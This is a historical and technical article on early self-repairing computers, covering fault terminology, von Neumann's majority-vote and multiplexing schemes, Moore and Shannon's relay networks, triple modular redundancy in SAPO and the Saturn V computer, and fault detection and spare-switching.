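# Self-repairing computing machines: early proposals and what they imply for machine autonomy

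## What a self-repairing computer is and why one was wanted

A self-repairing computer detects faults in its own parts or programs and removes them or works around them without a technician. Engineers and mathematicians began to propose such machines in the late 1940s, and by 1969 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA laboratory in California that builds planetary spacecraft, had an experimental one running. The original motive was that the first electronic computers contained thousands of short-lived parts, stopped every few hours and needed people at hand day and night. The need was stronger on spacecraft, because no technician can follow a probe to another planet.

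The name was in common use by the late 1960s. *Experiences in Fault Tolerant Computing, 1947 – 1971*, Carter's recollections of an engineering career that ran from the US Army's ENIAC to IBM's research division, lists several papers from 1967 to 1969 on "self-repairing" or "automatically repaired" computers. Self-repair also bears on the control of machines, because whoever maintains a machine can stop maintaining it. In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing already expected computers to take over the work of the people who tended them.

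### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in a part or a design. An error is the wrong value or state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the machine doesn't do its job. For example, a burnt-out vacuum tube in an adding circuit is a fault. If the circuit's next addition then has a 0 where a 1 belongs, that is an error, and if the wrong digit reaches a printed gunnery table, the machine has failed. A dead tube does no harm if no program uses its circuit, and neither does a wrong digit if a later check corrects it. Self-repair works by stopping faults from leading to failures.

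*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for the vocabulary. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie adds that when a component fails, the system that contains it acquires a fault. The burnt-out tube is therefore a fault in the computer, though the computer may still do its job.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault passes and leaves the part sound, while a permanent fault lasts until the part is replaced or bypassed. A dip in the supply voltage, for example, can corrupt a number without damaging any tube. U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) records that such fluctuations troubled ENIAC until its operators put a motor and generator between the mains and the machine. The two kinds of fault need different remedies. Repeating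 the calculation works after a transient fault but doesn't fix a burnt-out tube, and replacing a tube after a transient fault wastes a good part. Some faults fit neither description well. The U.S. Army's *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC* describes borderline tubes that misbehaved only once in a hundred to a thousand times, so a tube could pass a short test and still spoil a long calculation.

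Every method of self-repair relies on redundancy, which is equipment, information or time beyond what the task needs, added so that the machine can detect or survive faults. A second adder is redundant equipment, and running the same calculation twice uses redundant time. The mathematician John von Neumann gave an example of redundant information from the nervous system in his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A nerve reports a pressure by the rate of its pulses, in effect by counting. Conveying a number of about a million this way takes a million pulses, while binary notation needs only about 20 digits. But one missed pulse hardly changes the count, whereas one wrong binary digit can make the number badly wrong.

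### Dorrough's definition and four grades of repair

In January 1969 a journal of the electrical engineers' institute IEEE published an explicit definition. Dorrough (1969), in *A Methodical Approach to Analyzing and Synthesizing a Self-Repairing Computer*, reserved the term "self-repair" for systems that can correct internal error or compensate for it "by means of redundancy, monitoring, and learning capacity". (Dorrough treated "failure" and "error" as synonyms, so his "error" covers more than the word does here.)

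Redundancy, in this definition, means using two or more structures for the same task. The structures may be alike, such as three identical engines on a jet aircraft, or different, such as the oars and sail of a small boat. Monitoring is the set of methods a system uses to isolate the sources of error within itself. Learning capacity is the potential to learn about those sources, and about the system's own control functions, before or during the task. Dorrough thought it virtually certain that correcting errors always requires redundancy, whereas detecting them sometimes does not.

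Learning is the hardest condition to meet. Read strictly, it excludes a machine that swaps in spare units by a fixed rule, which is what most engineers of the time meant by self-repair, though a stored record of which units have failed might satisfy a looser reading. Dorrough had a distant goal in mind, an eventual "self-repairing android".

It is more useful to grade machines by what they do about a fault:

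- **Masking a fault.** The machine outvotes or absorbs a wrong signal so that it never affects the result. The bad part stays where it is, so nothing has been mended in the everyday sense, and each further fault eats into the protection.
- **Switching in a spare.** The machine detects that a unit has gone wrong, works out which one, disconnects it and connects a duplicate. This restores full strength until the spares run out.
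- **Correcting the program.** A design fault, meaning a mistake in the plan or program, is present in every copy of a unit. Identical copies will therefore agree on the same wrong answer, and an identical spare will repeat it. The remedy has to be a different program, whether a programmer wrote it in advance or the machine produces it.
- **Making new parts.** The machine manufactures replacements, so that its store of spares no longer limits its life.

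Dorrough noted a related division among researchers. Some regarded self-repair as regeneration, in which the system renews a failing structure, and others as the use of redundant structures already inside it. Nearly everything engineers built used redundancy.

The best-known early design that points towards regeneration is in von Neumann's lecture, which describes an automaton that builds a copy of itself. It has a constructing unit, which assembles whatever machine a coded description specifies; a copying unit, which duplicates the description; and a control unit, which inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. The automaton reproduces when it is given a description of itself. It can be built from about a dozen kinds of elementary part, which float ready-made in a reservoir around it. Because the automaton only has to assemble these parts, the design leaves open closure,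 the degree to which a system can make the parts and materials it needs to keep itself going.

### Three senses of autonomy

People call a self-repairing machine "autonomous", which can mean at least three things: that it runs without help (operational autonomy), that it survives without outside supplies (material self-sufficiency), or that it decides what to pursue (authority over aims).

A machine can have one of these without the others. A spacecraft computer with spare parts may run for years unaided, which is operational autonomy, but its spares are finite and people on the ground choose its mission. In principle, a machine could also select its own goals and still depend on a technician to replace its tubes.

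Masking and spares extend a machine's operational autonomy. To be materially self-sufficient, it would need to manufacture parts and have energy and raw materials. No level of repair by itself gives a machine authority over its aims. Correcting the program comes closest, because the program also contains the instructions that define the machine's task. A machine that could rewrite those instructions to remove mistakes could also change the task, unless its designers prevented it.

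### The arithmetic of many parts

It was the number of parts, more than the quality of any one of them, that made early computers unreliable. Let λ be the failure rate of a part, the probability per hour that a part still working will fail. Suppose that λ is constant, so that an old part is no likelier to fail in the next hour than a new one. In a short interval dt a fraction λdt of the surviving parts then fails. The reliability R(t), which is the probability that a part still works after t hours, obeys dR/dt = −λR with R(0) = 1, and the solution is

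R(t) = e^(−λt).

The mean life is the area under this curve, 1/λ. Only 37 per cent of parts (e^(−1)) last that long.

A computer without redundancy works only while every part works. If it has n similar parts that fail independently, each at a constant rate λ, their reliabilities multiply. The machine's chance of running for a time t without a failure is then e^(−nλt), the same as for a single part with failure rate nλ. In a machine with 20,000 tubes, each with a mean life of 100,000 hours (more than eleven years), the failure rate is 0.00001 per hour for each tube and 0.2 per hour for the machine, so a tube fails about every 5 hours. The chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure is e^(−1.6), or about 20 per cent, and the chance of getting through a full day is below 1 per cent. For the machine to average a year between failures, each tube would need a mean life of 20,000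 years.

These numbers are close to what happened. The ENIAC entry in Weik's *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (1955) lists 17,468 tubes and an average error-free run of 5.6 hours. U.S. Army Ordnance attributed ninety per cent of service interruptions to tube failures. Together, these figures imply one tube-related interruption for roughly every 109,000 hours of tube operation. But the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change* reports that only one tube was lost every day or two, while Weik's figures imply some twenty interruptions a week. The counts may describe different years, or many interruptions may have come from tubes that malfunctioned without failing completely.

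The formula is only a rough guide, though. Dorrough pointed out that the exponential curve follows from a constant failure rate, and that other patterns of ageing give other curves. It is doubtful that tubes failed independently, since the U.S. Army counted nine power failures at ENIAC in November and December 1947, and a single one might spoil four or five tubes. A count of tubes can also be misleading. ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, had 3,563 tubes, about a fifth as many, so with equally good tubes it should have run for about 27 hours between errors, but Weik's EDVAC entry gives 8 hours. Diodes, relays and connections fail too, and the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1955) mentions one EDVAC unit, since replaced, that had caused frequent breakdowns.

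### Who did the repairing

People did. ENIAC needed at least six technicians, spread over three shifts a day and seven days a week, according to Weik's survey, and engineers came in when it broke down completely. In 1955 the staff tried to run it for 164 hours a week and got 113 good hours. The Office of Naval Research reported for most of 1954 that an average week of 168 hours included 75.1 hours of engineering work on ENIAC, 45.9 of them unscheduled. (Weik's figures for that year are kinder to the machine, so the two counts must have drawn the line between good and bad time in different places.)

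The staff improved with practice. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) describes long stoppages and short runs in the first years at the Army's proving ground in Maryland, then about 100 trouble-free hours a week during the last six years of use. Technicians life-tested tubes and kept statistics on how they failed. According to the Computer History Museum, the team could eventually find and replace a dead tube in 15 minutes. This was fast for a machine with almost 18,000 tubes, but it still required a team in the room.

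By then, machines were doing some of the diagnosis themselves. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, programmers wrote a test program for the Whirlwind computer that located faults in its input and output equipment. In a trial that the Office of Naval Research described, someone plugged a worn tube into the magnetic drum system, and within seconds the typewriter printed the tube's bay, jack and socket. The program matched symptoms against a catalogue. If it found no match, it printed the symptoms, and the engineers searched for the fault by hand and added what they found to the catalogue. In Dorrough's terms, Whirlwind had monitoring for part of its equipment, but people still made the corrections, such as replacing a tube.

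### Von Neumann's comparison with living organisms

Von Neumann gave his 1948 lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, to an audience that included brain researchers. He measured reliability by the number of operations rather than the hours used in the reliability formula. A fast computer might carry out 10^12 operations on a typical problem. Engineers then considered a telephone relay acceptable if it failed once in 10^8 operations and excellent if it failed once in 10^9. At those rates a single problem would contain 10,000 mistakes with acceptable relays, or 1,000 with excellent ones. Even parts that erred once in 10^12 operations would spoil about 63 per cent of such problems, so von Neumann asked for an error probability small compared with 10^−12. He called this standard higher than good industrial practice but "not prohibitively higher", although it required parts more than a thousand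 times as reliable as an excellent relay.

The demand was so severe because a single bad step in a computation can make the whole answer worthless. Von Neumann guessed that nearly 30 per cent of steps could do this. A microphone or a radar set also goes through enormous numbers of steps, but their effects add up, so one bad step spoils only its small share of the result.

Organisms manage far longer chains. He estimated some 10^20 nerve actuations in a normal human lifetime, without one malfunction that the organism could not correct by itself. From this he inferred that the body detects malfunctions, readjusts to limit their effects, and later corrects the faulty components or blocks them permanently. The claim depends heavily on its restriction to normal lifetimes. Warren McCulloch, who opened the discussion afterwards, spoke for psychiatry, which deals with brains that do give wrong answers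 and whose design nobody knows. Still, the difference in degree between organisms and machines is hard to dispute.

Organisms limit the harm an error does and deal with its cause later. Computer engineers took the opposite approach. They designed machines to make any error "as conspicuous, as disastrous, as possible", in von Neumann's words, so that people could step in at once. In EDVAC, for example, two arithmetic units performed every computation simultaneously, and any discrepancy halted the machine. A designer of self-repair would have used the second unit to keep the machine running.

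Von Neumann thought this policy reasonable for the time. A malfunction might be the first sign of general degeneration, and a computer that had begun to go wrong was more likely to get worse than to recover. He traced this partly to materials. In a vacuum tube, vibration can bring closely spaced pieces of metal into contact, and the short circuit may solder them together permanently, whereas an injured nerve membrane usually restores itself. Engineers also diagnosed faults on the assumption that only one component had failed, so they had good reason to stop the machine before a second did. The underlying problem was that they had no adequate theory of automata and so could not tell a harmless fault from a dangerous one, which is why he described their behaviour as "overcaution, generated by ignorance".

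The biologist Paul Weiss objected that a machine's safeguards cover only the contingencies its designer has foreseen, whereas a nervous system still functions after its pathways have changed in many unpredictable ways. This remains a serious difficulty for any fixed scheme of repair, and Dorrough's learning capacity would have to overcome it. Von Neumann declined to explain how evolution had given nervous systems this ability. He answered that almost every well-planned machine already contained some organs that recognised and corrected errors automatically, within limited areas. In the lecture itself he had gone a little further, saying that engineers could certainly design an automaton to operate normally despite a limited number of malfunctions. He later worked out one way of doing so, by majority vote.

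## Hiding faults by majority vote

A computer can survive a faulty part if other parts doing the same job outvote it. Von Neumann (1952) worked out much of the mathematics in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of five lectures at the California Institute of Technology that appeared in print in 1956. He imagined a machine built from simple components he called organs. Each input and output of an organ is on or off, and in each operation the organ gives the wrong output with a small probability ε.

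Without some means of correction, such errors accumulate until the output is meaningless. One example in the lectures is a memory organ that holds a 1 by repeatedly sending a pulse back to itself. If it errs with probability ε in each cycle, the chance that it still holds the right value after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With ε = 0.005, this is 68 per cent after 100 cycles and barely above 50 per cent after 500.

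### The majority organ

A majority organ has three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them carry. To use it against errors, a designer builds three copies of a circuit, gives them the same data and connects their outputs to the organ. Suppose each copy is wrong independently with probability η. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3η²(1 − η), and the chance that all three are wrong is η³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³.

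The organ's own errors count too. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works properly, or if the majority is right and the organ errs. Adding the two cases gives the probability of a wrong output:

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each circuit is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the organ errs 1 per cent of the time, the majority of three circuits is wrong with probability 0.028, so η′ is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 3.7 per cent. If the designer triplicates the whole arrangement and votes again, the error falls to 1.4 per cent, and further rounds bring it down to 1.03 per cent. The error can never fall below 1 per cent, because a single organ always produces the final value.

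Voting makes things worse if the organ is unreliable enough. If ε is 20 per cent, the error rate of the same circuits rises from 10 per cent to 22, then 27, then 31, and on towards 50 per cent, where the output carries no information. The error rate drifts towards 50 per cent whenever ε is 1/6 or more, however good the circuits were at the start. To see why, suppose the inputs are right only slightly more often than wrong, with η = ½ − d for some small d. A faultless vote would raise this lead from d to 1.5d, and the organ's own errors then multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The lead grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which requires ε to be less than 1/6.

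Von Neumann credited his 1951 discussions with the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann. In an interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann recalled assuming that each unit was right only slightly more than half the time. He and his colleagues connected majority voters in a random pattern and tried to prove that the result would improve exponentially as they added more voters. If the voters are faultless and the units are right 51 per cent of the time, their majority is right 51.5 per cent of the time, the next round gives 52.2 per cent, and the figure keeps rising with further rounds. The limit of 1/6 appears because the voters also make mistakes.

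For the same reason, a single vote at the end of a long calculation is not enough. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) that unreliable components would have to take the vote, so one would need votes on the votes, a case of "Who will watch the watchman". In the lectures, von Neumann therefore placed majority organs throughout the network. But the formula for η′ holds only when all three inputs should carry the same value. A computing organ receives different digits on its inputs, and there the errors can add up to ε + 3η. Voting organs therefore have to alternate with computing organs, and the proof for such a network requires ε to be below 0.0073. Further triplication could raise this threshold, but not the limit of 1/6. With organs that err 0.41 per cent of the time, the construction keeps the machine's error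 at 2 per cent.

This requires too many organs to be useful in practice. Each additional step in the chain from input to output roughly triples the number of organs. Von Neumann considered a chain of 160 steps, which he didn't think excessive for an ordinary calculation. Such a chain would multiply the number of organs by 3^160, or about 2 × 10^76, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

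### Bundles of lines

His other scheme, multiplexing, avoids both the tripling at every step and the floor at ε. Each wire of the original design becomes a bundle of N wires, all carrying the same message. The bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and no if at most 7 per cent are on, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Because no single organ decides the answer, the answer can be more reliable than any organ.

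Each organ of the original design is replaced by N organs working side by side, each taking one line from every input bundle. These organs do the computing but degrade the signal slightly. Suppose three bundles of five lines feed five majority organs. Two of the bundles should be on, but each has one line wrongly off, and the third bundle is entirely off. If the two wrong lines feed different organs, only three of the five output lines are on, compared with four in each of the two bundles that should be on. After a few such steps, the share of lines that are on falls into the middle range, where the bundle's intended value is uncertain.

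A restoring organ therefore follows each computing step. The version built from majority organs splits every line into three, shuffles all the branches and feeds them in threes to N organs. The shuffle is essential because the three branches of one line always carry the same signal, so a vote among them would correct nothing. If a fraction α of the incoming lines is on, about 3α² − 2α³ of the outgoing lines will be on. A bundle with 90 per cent of its lines on goes to 97.2 per cent after one pass and 99.8 per cent after two, while one at 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent and then 0.2 per cent. Von Neumann compared this to electronic circuits, in which some tubes carry out the logic and others amplify the signal.

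For his numerical results, von Neumann used a different elementary organ, the Sheffer stroke, whose output is on unless both inputs are on. Engineers now call it a NAND gate, and any logical network can be built from it alone. Multiplexing with these organs works only if ε is below 0.0107. With worse organs, the risk of malfunction stays above a certain level however large the bundle is. He chose ε = 0.005 and calculated the probability that one multiplexed operation malfunctions. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated the figures from the formula in the text.

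| Lines in a bundle | Von Neumann's figure | Recalculated figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^−2 | 2.98 × 10^−2 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10^−3 | 3.08 × 10^−3 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10^−4 | 3.68 × 10^−4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^−6 | 6.10 × 10^−6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 2.90 × 10^−10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^−19 | 9.20 × 10^−19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^−23 | 5.52 × 10^−23 |

The two columns differ by a factor of less than five, which matters little when each additional thousand lines cuts the risk roughly tenfold. (Shannon gave 10^−20 for the equivalent of 20,000 lines, which is lower than either column.) A bundle of a thousand lines malfunctions about once in 37 operations, more often than a single organ, which errs once in 200.

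Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds. In eight hours the tubes operate 1.4 × 10^13 times. For the machine to average one error in that time, the probability of a malfunction must be about 7 × 10^−14 per operation, which requires bundles of 14,000 lines. Each line needs three organs, one for computing and two for restoring, so 42,000 organs replace each tube and the computer needs about 105 million. He called this impractical with the components of the day.

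Von Neumann did not think this much redundancy unreasonable for something as finely built as the nervous system. Assuming 10^13 organs that each act ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years, he calculated that it would need bundles of about 28,000 lines. He left open whether the brain works like this, since nerves seem to use pulse rates as well as on-or-off signals. Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than real brains were likely to contain.

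The overhead at least grows slowly with the size of the machine. According to Gács and Reif (1988), von Neumann's design replaces a circuit of n perfect components with one that has on the order of n log n unreliable components. A bigger machine needs somewhat thicker bundles, but the number of components doesn't grow as steeply as it does with repeated triplication.

### What the proof assumes

These results all assume that organs err independently and with the same fixed probability. Von Neumann said that this was unrealistic. An organ's chance of error may depend on its inputs, age and surroundings, and will differ from one organ to the next. Errors are not independent when they come from power dips like ENIAC's or from a design fault that every copy shares.

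The model also suits transient faults better than permanent ones. If dead organs accumulated until well over 1 per cent of outputs were wrong, the machine would be outside the range the calculation covers.

Von Neumann assumed that organs could err but the connections between them could not, although a multiplexed machine would contain an enormous number of shuffled connections. Gács noted in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* that von Neumann had to make this assumption, and gave a construction that does without it. The shuffling also raises a problem where signals loop back to the organ they came from. Errors can then become correlated, and the machine may retain a mistake and repeat it. Von Neumann suggested a way of permuting the lines that he thought would prevent this, but he did not prove that it would.

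### Moore and Shannon's relays

A relay is a switch whose contact should close when current flows through its coil. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) showed that enough relays, properly arranged, make a circuit as reliable as one likes, however unreliable the relays are. This result seems to contradict the limits on ε.

A small network shows how this is possible. Suppose that a contact is closed 60 per cent of the time when it should be closed, and 40 per cent of the time when it should be open. Replace it with five such contacts wired as a bridge: two parallel paths with two contacts each, and a fifth contact joining their midpoints. If each contact is closed with probability p, independently of the others, current can get through with probability

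h(p) = 2p² + 2p³ − 5p⁴ + 2p⁵.

For p = 0.6 this gives 0.66, and for p = 0.4 it gives 0.34, so the bridge is a slightly better switch than a single contact. Replacing every contact in the bridge with another bridge gives 0.75 and 0.25. After five rounds the network has 3,125 contacts and is closed 99.6 per cent of the time when it should be, and 0.4 per cent of the time when it shouldn't. Further rounds can bring the error rate as close to zero as desired.

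The curve h(p) is S-shaped. It lies below the diagonal for small p and above it for large p, so repetition drives the two probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Generalized S-Shapedness of Reliability Functions* credits Moore and Shannon with the general theorem that if a network's reliability curve crosses the diagonal, it does so in this way. For the method to work, the crossing must lie between the relay's two probabilities. A contact that is equally likely to be closed whether or not its coil carries current is therefore useless.

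In a relay network, the wiring corrects faults because current flows whenever it has a closed path, so no component has to count votes. The model also treats the junctions as perfect. *Reliability Analysis of Minimal Hammock-based Logical Gate Networks* explicitly assumes completely reliable nodes and relays that fail with a given probability. In von Neumann's networks, by contrast, an organ takes every vote and introduces errors of its own.

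Later work suggests that a limit like the one for voting organs also applies to designs other than von Neumann's. *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (1988) considers formulas, which are networks in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. If the gates fail at random, the failure probability that any such formula can tolerate has a limit strictly below ½. Formulas that tolerate failures must also be deeper, and therefore slower, than ordinary ones.

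### Three copies of a unit

Few engineers could build with bundles of thousands of lines, but using three copies of a unit was practical. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed this arrangement for space and military computers that nobody could service while they ran. They were concerned with permanent faults, so the relevant quantity is the probability R that a unit survives the whole mission.

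Suppose that the voter is perfect and that the three units fail independently. The trio works if all three units survive, with probability R³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3R²(1 − R). The total is

3R² − 2R³.

This is the same majority formula, with the chance of being right in place of the chance of being wrong. Units with R = 0.9 make a trio with a reliability of 0.972, so the risk of failure falls from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. With R = 0.99 it falls from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. At R = 0.5 triplication makes no difference, and below that it lowers reliability, so units with R = 0.4 make a trio with a reliability of 0.352. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy can greatly improve equipment that is already reliable but is of little use, or even harmful, for equipment that isn't.

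If each unit has a constant failure rate λ, then R = e^(−λt) and the formula gives the trio a reliability of 3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt). The area under this curve is 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ), so the mean life of the trio is only five-sixths that of a single unit. Adding the average times between failures gives the same result. With three units running, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average. The trio then needs both remaining units, and one of them fails after a further 1/(2λ) on average, for a total of 5/(6λ).

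A designer may still want a trio for a short mission, because the trio is more reliable early on. After a tenth of a unit's mean life, a single unit has failed with probability 9.5 per cent and the trio with probability 2.5 per cent. After a hundredth, the figures are 1 per cent and 0.03 per cent. The two are equally reliable when R falls to one half, at 0.69 of the mean life. After a full mean life, the single unit has a 37 per cent chance of still working and the trio 31 per cent.

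### Voting module by module

For longer missions it is better to divide the computer into m modules, triplicate each of them, and vote after each one. If R₀ is the reliability of the whole computer without redundancy and the modules are equally reliable, each module has reliability R₀^(1/m), and the triplicated computer has reliability

(3R₀^(2/m) − 2R₀^(3/m))^m.

Lyons and Vanderkulk wanted 95 per cent reliability over a period equal to the original computer's mean life, for which R₀ is 0.37. Without redundancy, every component would have to last about twenty times longer. Triplicating the whole computer as one unit lowers the reliability to 0.31. Dividing it into ten modules and triplicating each raises the reliability to 0.77, and sixty modules reach the target of 0.95. More modules help because two failures are fatal only if they hit the same trio, which always happens when there is only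 one trio but usually doesn't when there are sixty.

Real voters also fail, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated them and counted each voter as part of the module it feeds. A failed voter then does no more harm than a failed module. Dividing the computer into more modules also adds voters, so beyond some point further division lowers reliability. Reliability is highest when a module is about as likely to fail as its voter. If each voter has a reliability of 0.999, the same computer is best divided into about 1,000 modules, which gives it a reliability of 0.988 but makes it about six times its original size. Sixty-seven modules are enough for a reliability of 0.95, at only 3.2 times the original size.

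Computers don't divide this neatly, because a unit such as the clock drives many others. If a designer triplicates the clock but leaves out the voters that should follow it, a clock that fails disables one copy of every module it drives. None of those trios can then outvote another faulty copy. For clocks of equal quality, Lyons and Vanderkulk found that this arrangement is more reliable than a single clock only up to about a fifth of the mean life of the driven equipment.

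Lyons and Vanderkulk simulated failures on an IBM 704 to study more realistic layouts. The program marked components as failed one at a time, choosing them at random but favouring those that fail more often, until the triplicated machine stopped working. Replacing every triplicated unit that had no voters with a single unit reduced reliability, but using their formulas to decide which of these units to replace improved it. They also compared these designs with an idealised machine that had voters at every input, to show what pure triplication could achieve, but thought that practical designs would seldom match it.

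### SAPO and the Saturn V computer

Antonín Svoboda and his colleagues designed SAPO, the first computer to use this kind of voting, in Prague between 1950 and 1956. It had about 7,000 relays, 400 vacuum tubes and a magnetic drum memory. Three arithmetic units carried out each operation in parallel, and the machine accepted a result if at least two agreed on it. If all three differed, it repeated the operation. Repetition suits relays because their faults are often transient, as when dust gets between the contacts. SAPO ran from 1957 until 1960, when a spark from a relay ignited lubricating oil and the machine burned down, a failure that triplication could not prevent because the fire destroyed all three units together.

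IBM used the module-by-module plan in the guidance computer of the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the Apollo missions to the Moon. Its designers divided the logic into seven modules, made three copies of each and placed voters between the modules. The computer could survive one failure in every module, but not two in the same module. The memory had two copies. A parity check, which tests whether the number of 1s in a word is odd or even as it should be, showed which copy was wrong, and the computer then read the other.

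The reliability usually given for this computer, 99.6 per cent over 250 hours, is a design estimate, not a flight record. If that figure depended only on seven equally reliable trios with perfect voters, the same logic without triplication would have been about 91 per cent reliable over the same period. The rocket needed its computer for only a few hours. A trio's risk of failure at first grows with the square of the time, so on these assumptions the risk over five hours would be about 1/2,500 of the risk over 250 hours.

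### Why masking is not yet repair

A vote corrects the result but leaves the faulty part in place. If the voters report nothing, a trio that has lost a unit gives the same outputs as a healthy one, so its users have no reason to suspect a fault. Yet it now works only as long as both remaining units do. With R = 0.9, a trio that starts a mission with one dead unit has a reliability of 0.9², or 0.81, compared with 0.972 for a healthy trio and 0.9 for a single sound unit. An undetected fault can therefore leave a triplicated computer less reliable than an ordinary one, so there is good reason to test each copy separately before launch.

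Triplicating everything is also expensive, and the designers of JPL's STAR computer later used voting only for the monitor that supervised the rest of the machine. Lyons and Vanderkulk pointed out that a modified voter can also indicate which unit disagreed with the other two. Someone still has to replace that unit, but the computer can continue to work without error during the replacement.

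## Finding a faulty part and switching in a spare

A computer that replaces its own faulty units has to do work that technicians used to do. In the machines von Neumann described in 1948, automatic checks could help find a faulty component, but people did a significant part of the search.

By the mid-1960s some engineers thought a computer could carry out the whole repair itself. At NASA's *Spaceborne Multiprocessing Seminar* (1966), E. C. Joseph of the computer manufacturer Univac described a machine with several processors for long space missions. It would detect an error, decide whether the fault was transient, locate the faulty unit, replace it with a spare, restore the interrupted work and resume.

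Masking works instantly, but a machine with standby spares needs some internal downtime to recover, as Breuer and Carlan noted in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (1982). How much downtime is acceptable depends on the task. Engineers from the aerospace company Autonetics told the 1966 seminar that a computer on a crewed flight to Mars would typically have five seconds to detect a fault, isolate it and switch to a backup in critical phases such as entry into Mars orbit.

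### Detecting the error

The most direct check is to have two units do the same work and compare the results, as EDVAC did. This catches almost any error that affects only one unit, but misses an error that both units make. It also doubles the equipment, and a disagreement doesn't show which unit is wrong.

Error-detecting codes need less equipment. A parity check on the number of 1s in a word needs only one extra digit. It detects one wrong digit, but a second one cancels the effect of the first. Suppose a word has 30 digits, each independently wrong once in a million times. About 3 words in 100,000 then contain one wrong digit and about 4 in 10 billion contain two, so the check misses only one bad word in 70,000. The check is much weaker when a single fault affects many digits, which Joseph warned could happen if an integrated circuit cracked. If the digits come out at random, parity misses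 about half of the bad words. Designers could arrange the logic so that one broken component didn't defeat the check, but this took extra connections, which lowered reliability.

The parities of two numbers also don't determine the parity of their sum. In binary, 1 and 2 each contain a single 1, and their sum, 11, contains two. But 1 + 1 gives 10, which contains only one. Remainders can be used instead, because the remainders of two numbers determine the remainder of their sum. Dividing 25 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing 14 by 3 leaves 2, so 25 + 14 must leave 0, as 39 does. A single wrong binary digit changes a number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 3, so it always changes the remainder. JPL's STAR computer used codes of this kind.

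Univac's design had further checks for errors that could disrupt a program. Joseph considered parity on memory addresses more important than parity on data, because jumping to the wrong instruction or writing in the wrong place does more harm than losing one digit of a number. Each instruction set a countdown timer, and if the timer reached zero before the instruction finished, the computer interrupted itself. Other circuits monitored the power supply and the temperature.

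None of these checks reveals a fault in an idle circuit. Diagnostic programs can find such faults by exercising the circuits on purpose, and the bibliography of Carter's memoir includes papers from 1953 on such programs for the ILLIAC and the IBM 701. Joseph proposed running a short diagnostic test periodically, for example before the computer issued a control command. If the test found nothing wrong, the preceding calculations would be accepted as correct. This is reasonable for permanent faults, but a transient fault could have occurred and disappeared before the test.

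### Deciding whether the fault will pass

A machine can recognise a transient fault by repeating the operation. If the error disappears, the unit can stay in service. If nine errors in ten were transient, a machine that replaced a unit after every error would discard nine sound units for each bad one. Borderline parts, like ENIAC's worst tubes, complicate the decision because they often work on the second attempt. In Univac's scheme, a program counted the errors and set how many to allow before it removed the unit.

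While the machine retries an operation, a permanently faulty unit remains connected and can spread wrong data, and a second fault may occur. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, modelled events that interfere with recovery. They found that trying to recover from a transient fault first can make a system less reliable than removing the suspect unit immediately. The best number of retries therefore depends on how common transient faults are and how much damage a delay can do.

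### The single-error principle

If only one component is faulty, an engineer can find it quickly by repeated halving. Testing half of the machine shows which half contains the fault, and the engineer then halves that part again, continuing until one component is left. Fifteen tests are enough for 20,000 tubes, since 2^15 is 32,768. Checking the tubes one at a time would take about 10,000 tests on average.

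Von Neumann called the assumption behind this method the single-error principle. Almost all the diagnostic techniques of 1948 relied on it, and he warned that with several faults, diagnosis became "an increasingly hopeless proposition".

Suppose an engineer tests a machine by temporarily replacing half of it with a copy known to be good. If there is one fault, the machine works when the faulty half is replaced and fails when the other half is. If there is a fault in each half, the machine fails whichever half the engineer replaces. The engineer wrongly concludes that the first half is sound, puts it back and searches the second. Every later test also fails because the fault in the first half is still there, and the search ends at an arbitrary component. A machine with 20,000 tubes has about 200 million possible pairs of faulty tubes. In principle, 28 yes-or-no answers could distinguish them,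 but the tests used in simple halving don't provide the necessary answers.

Designers still followed this principle thirty years later. Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, wrote that a computer able to tolerate more than three active faults at once would be prohibitively expensive. The practical course was to search for faults constantly and remove their effects, so that the machine never had two at the same time. This is difficult because a latent fault, one that has not yet caused an error, can remain undetected until another fault occurs.

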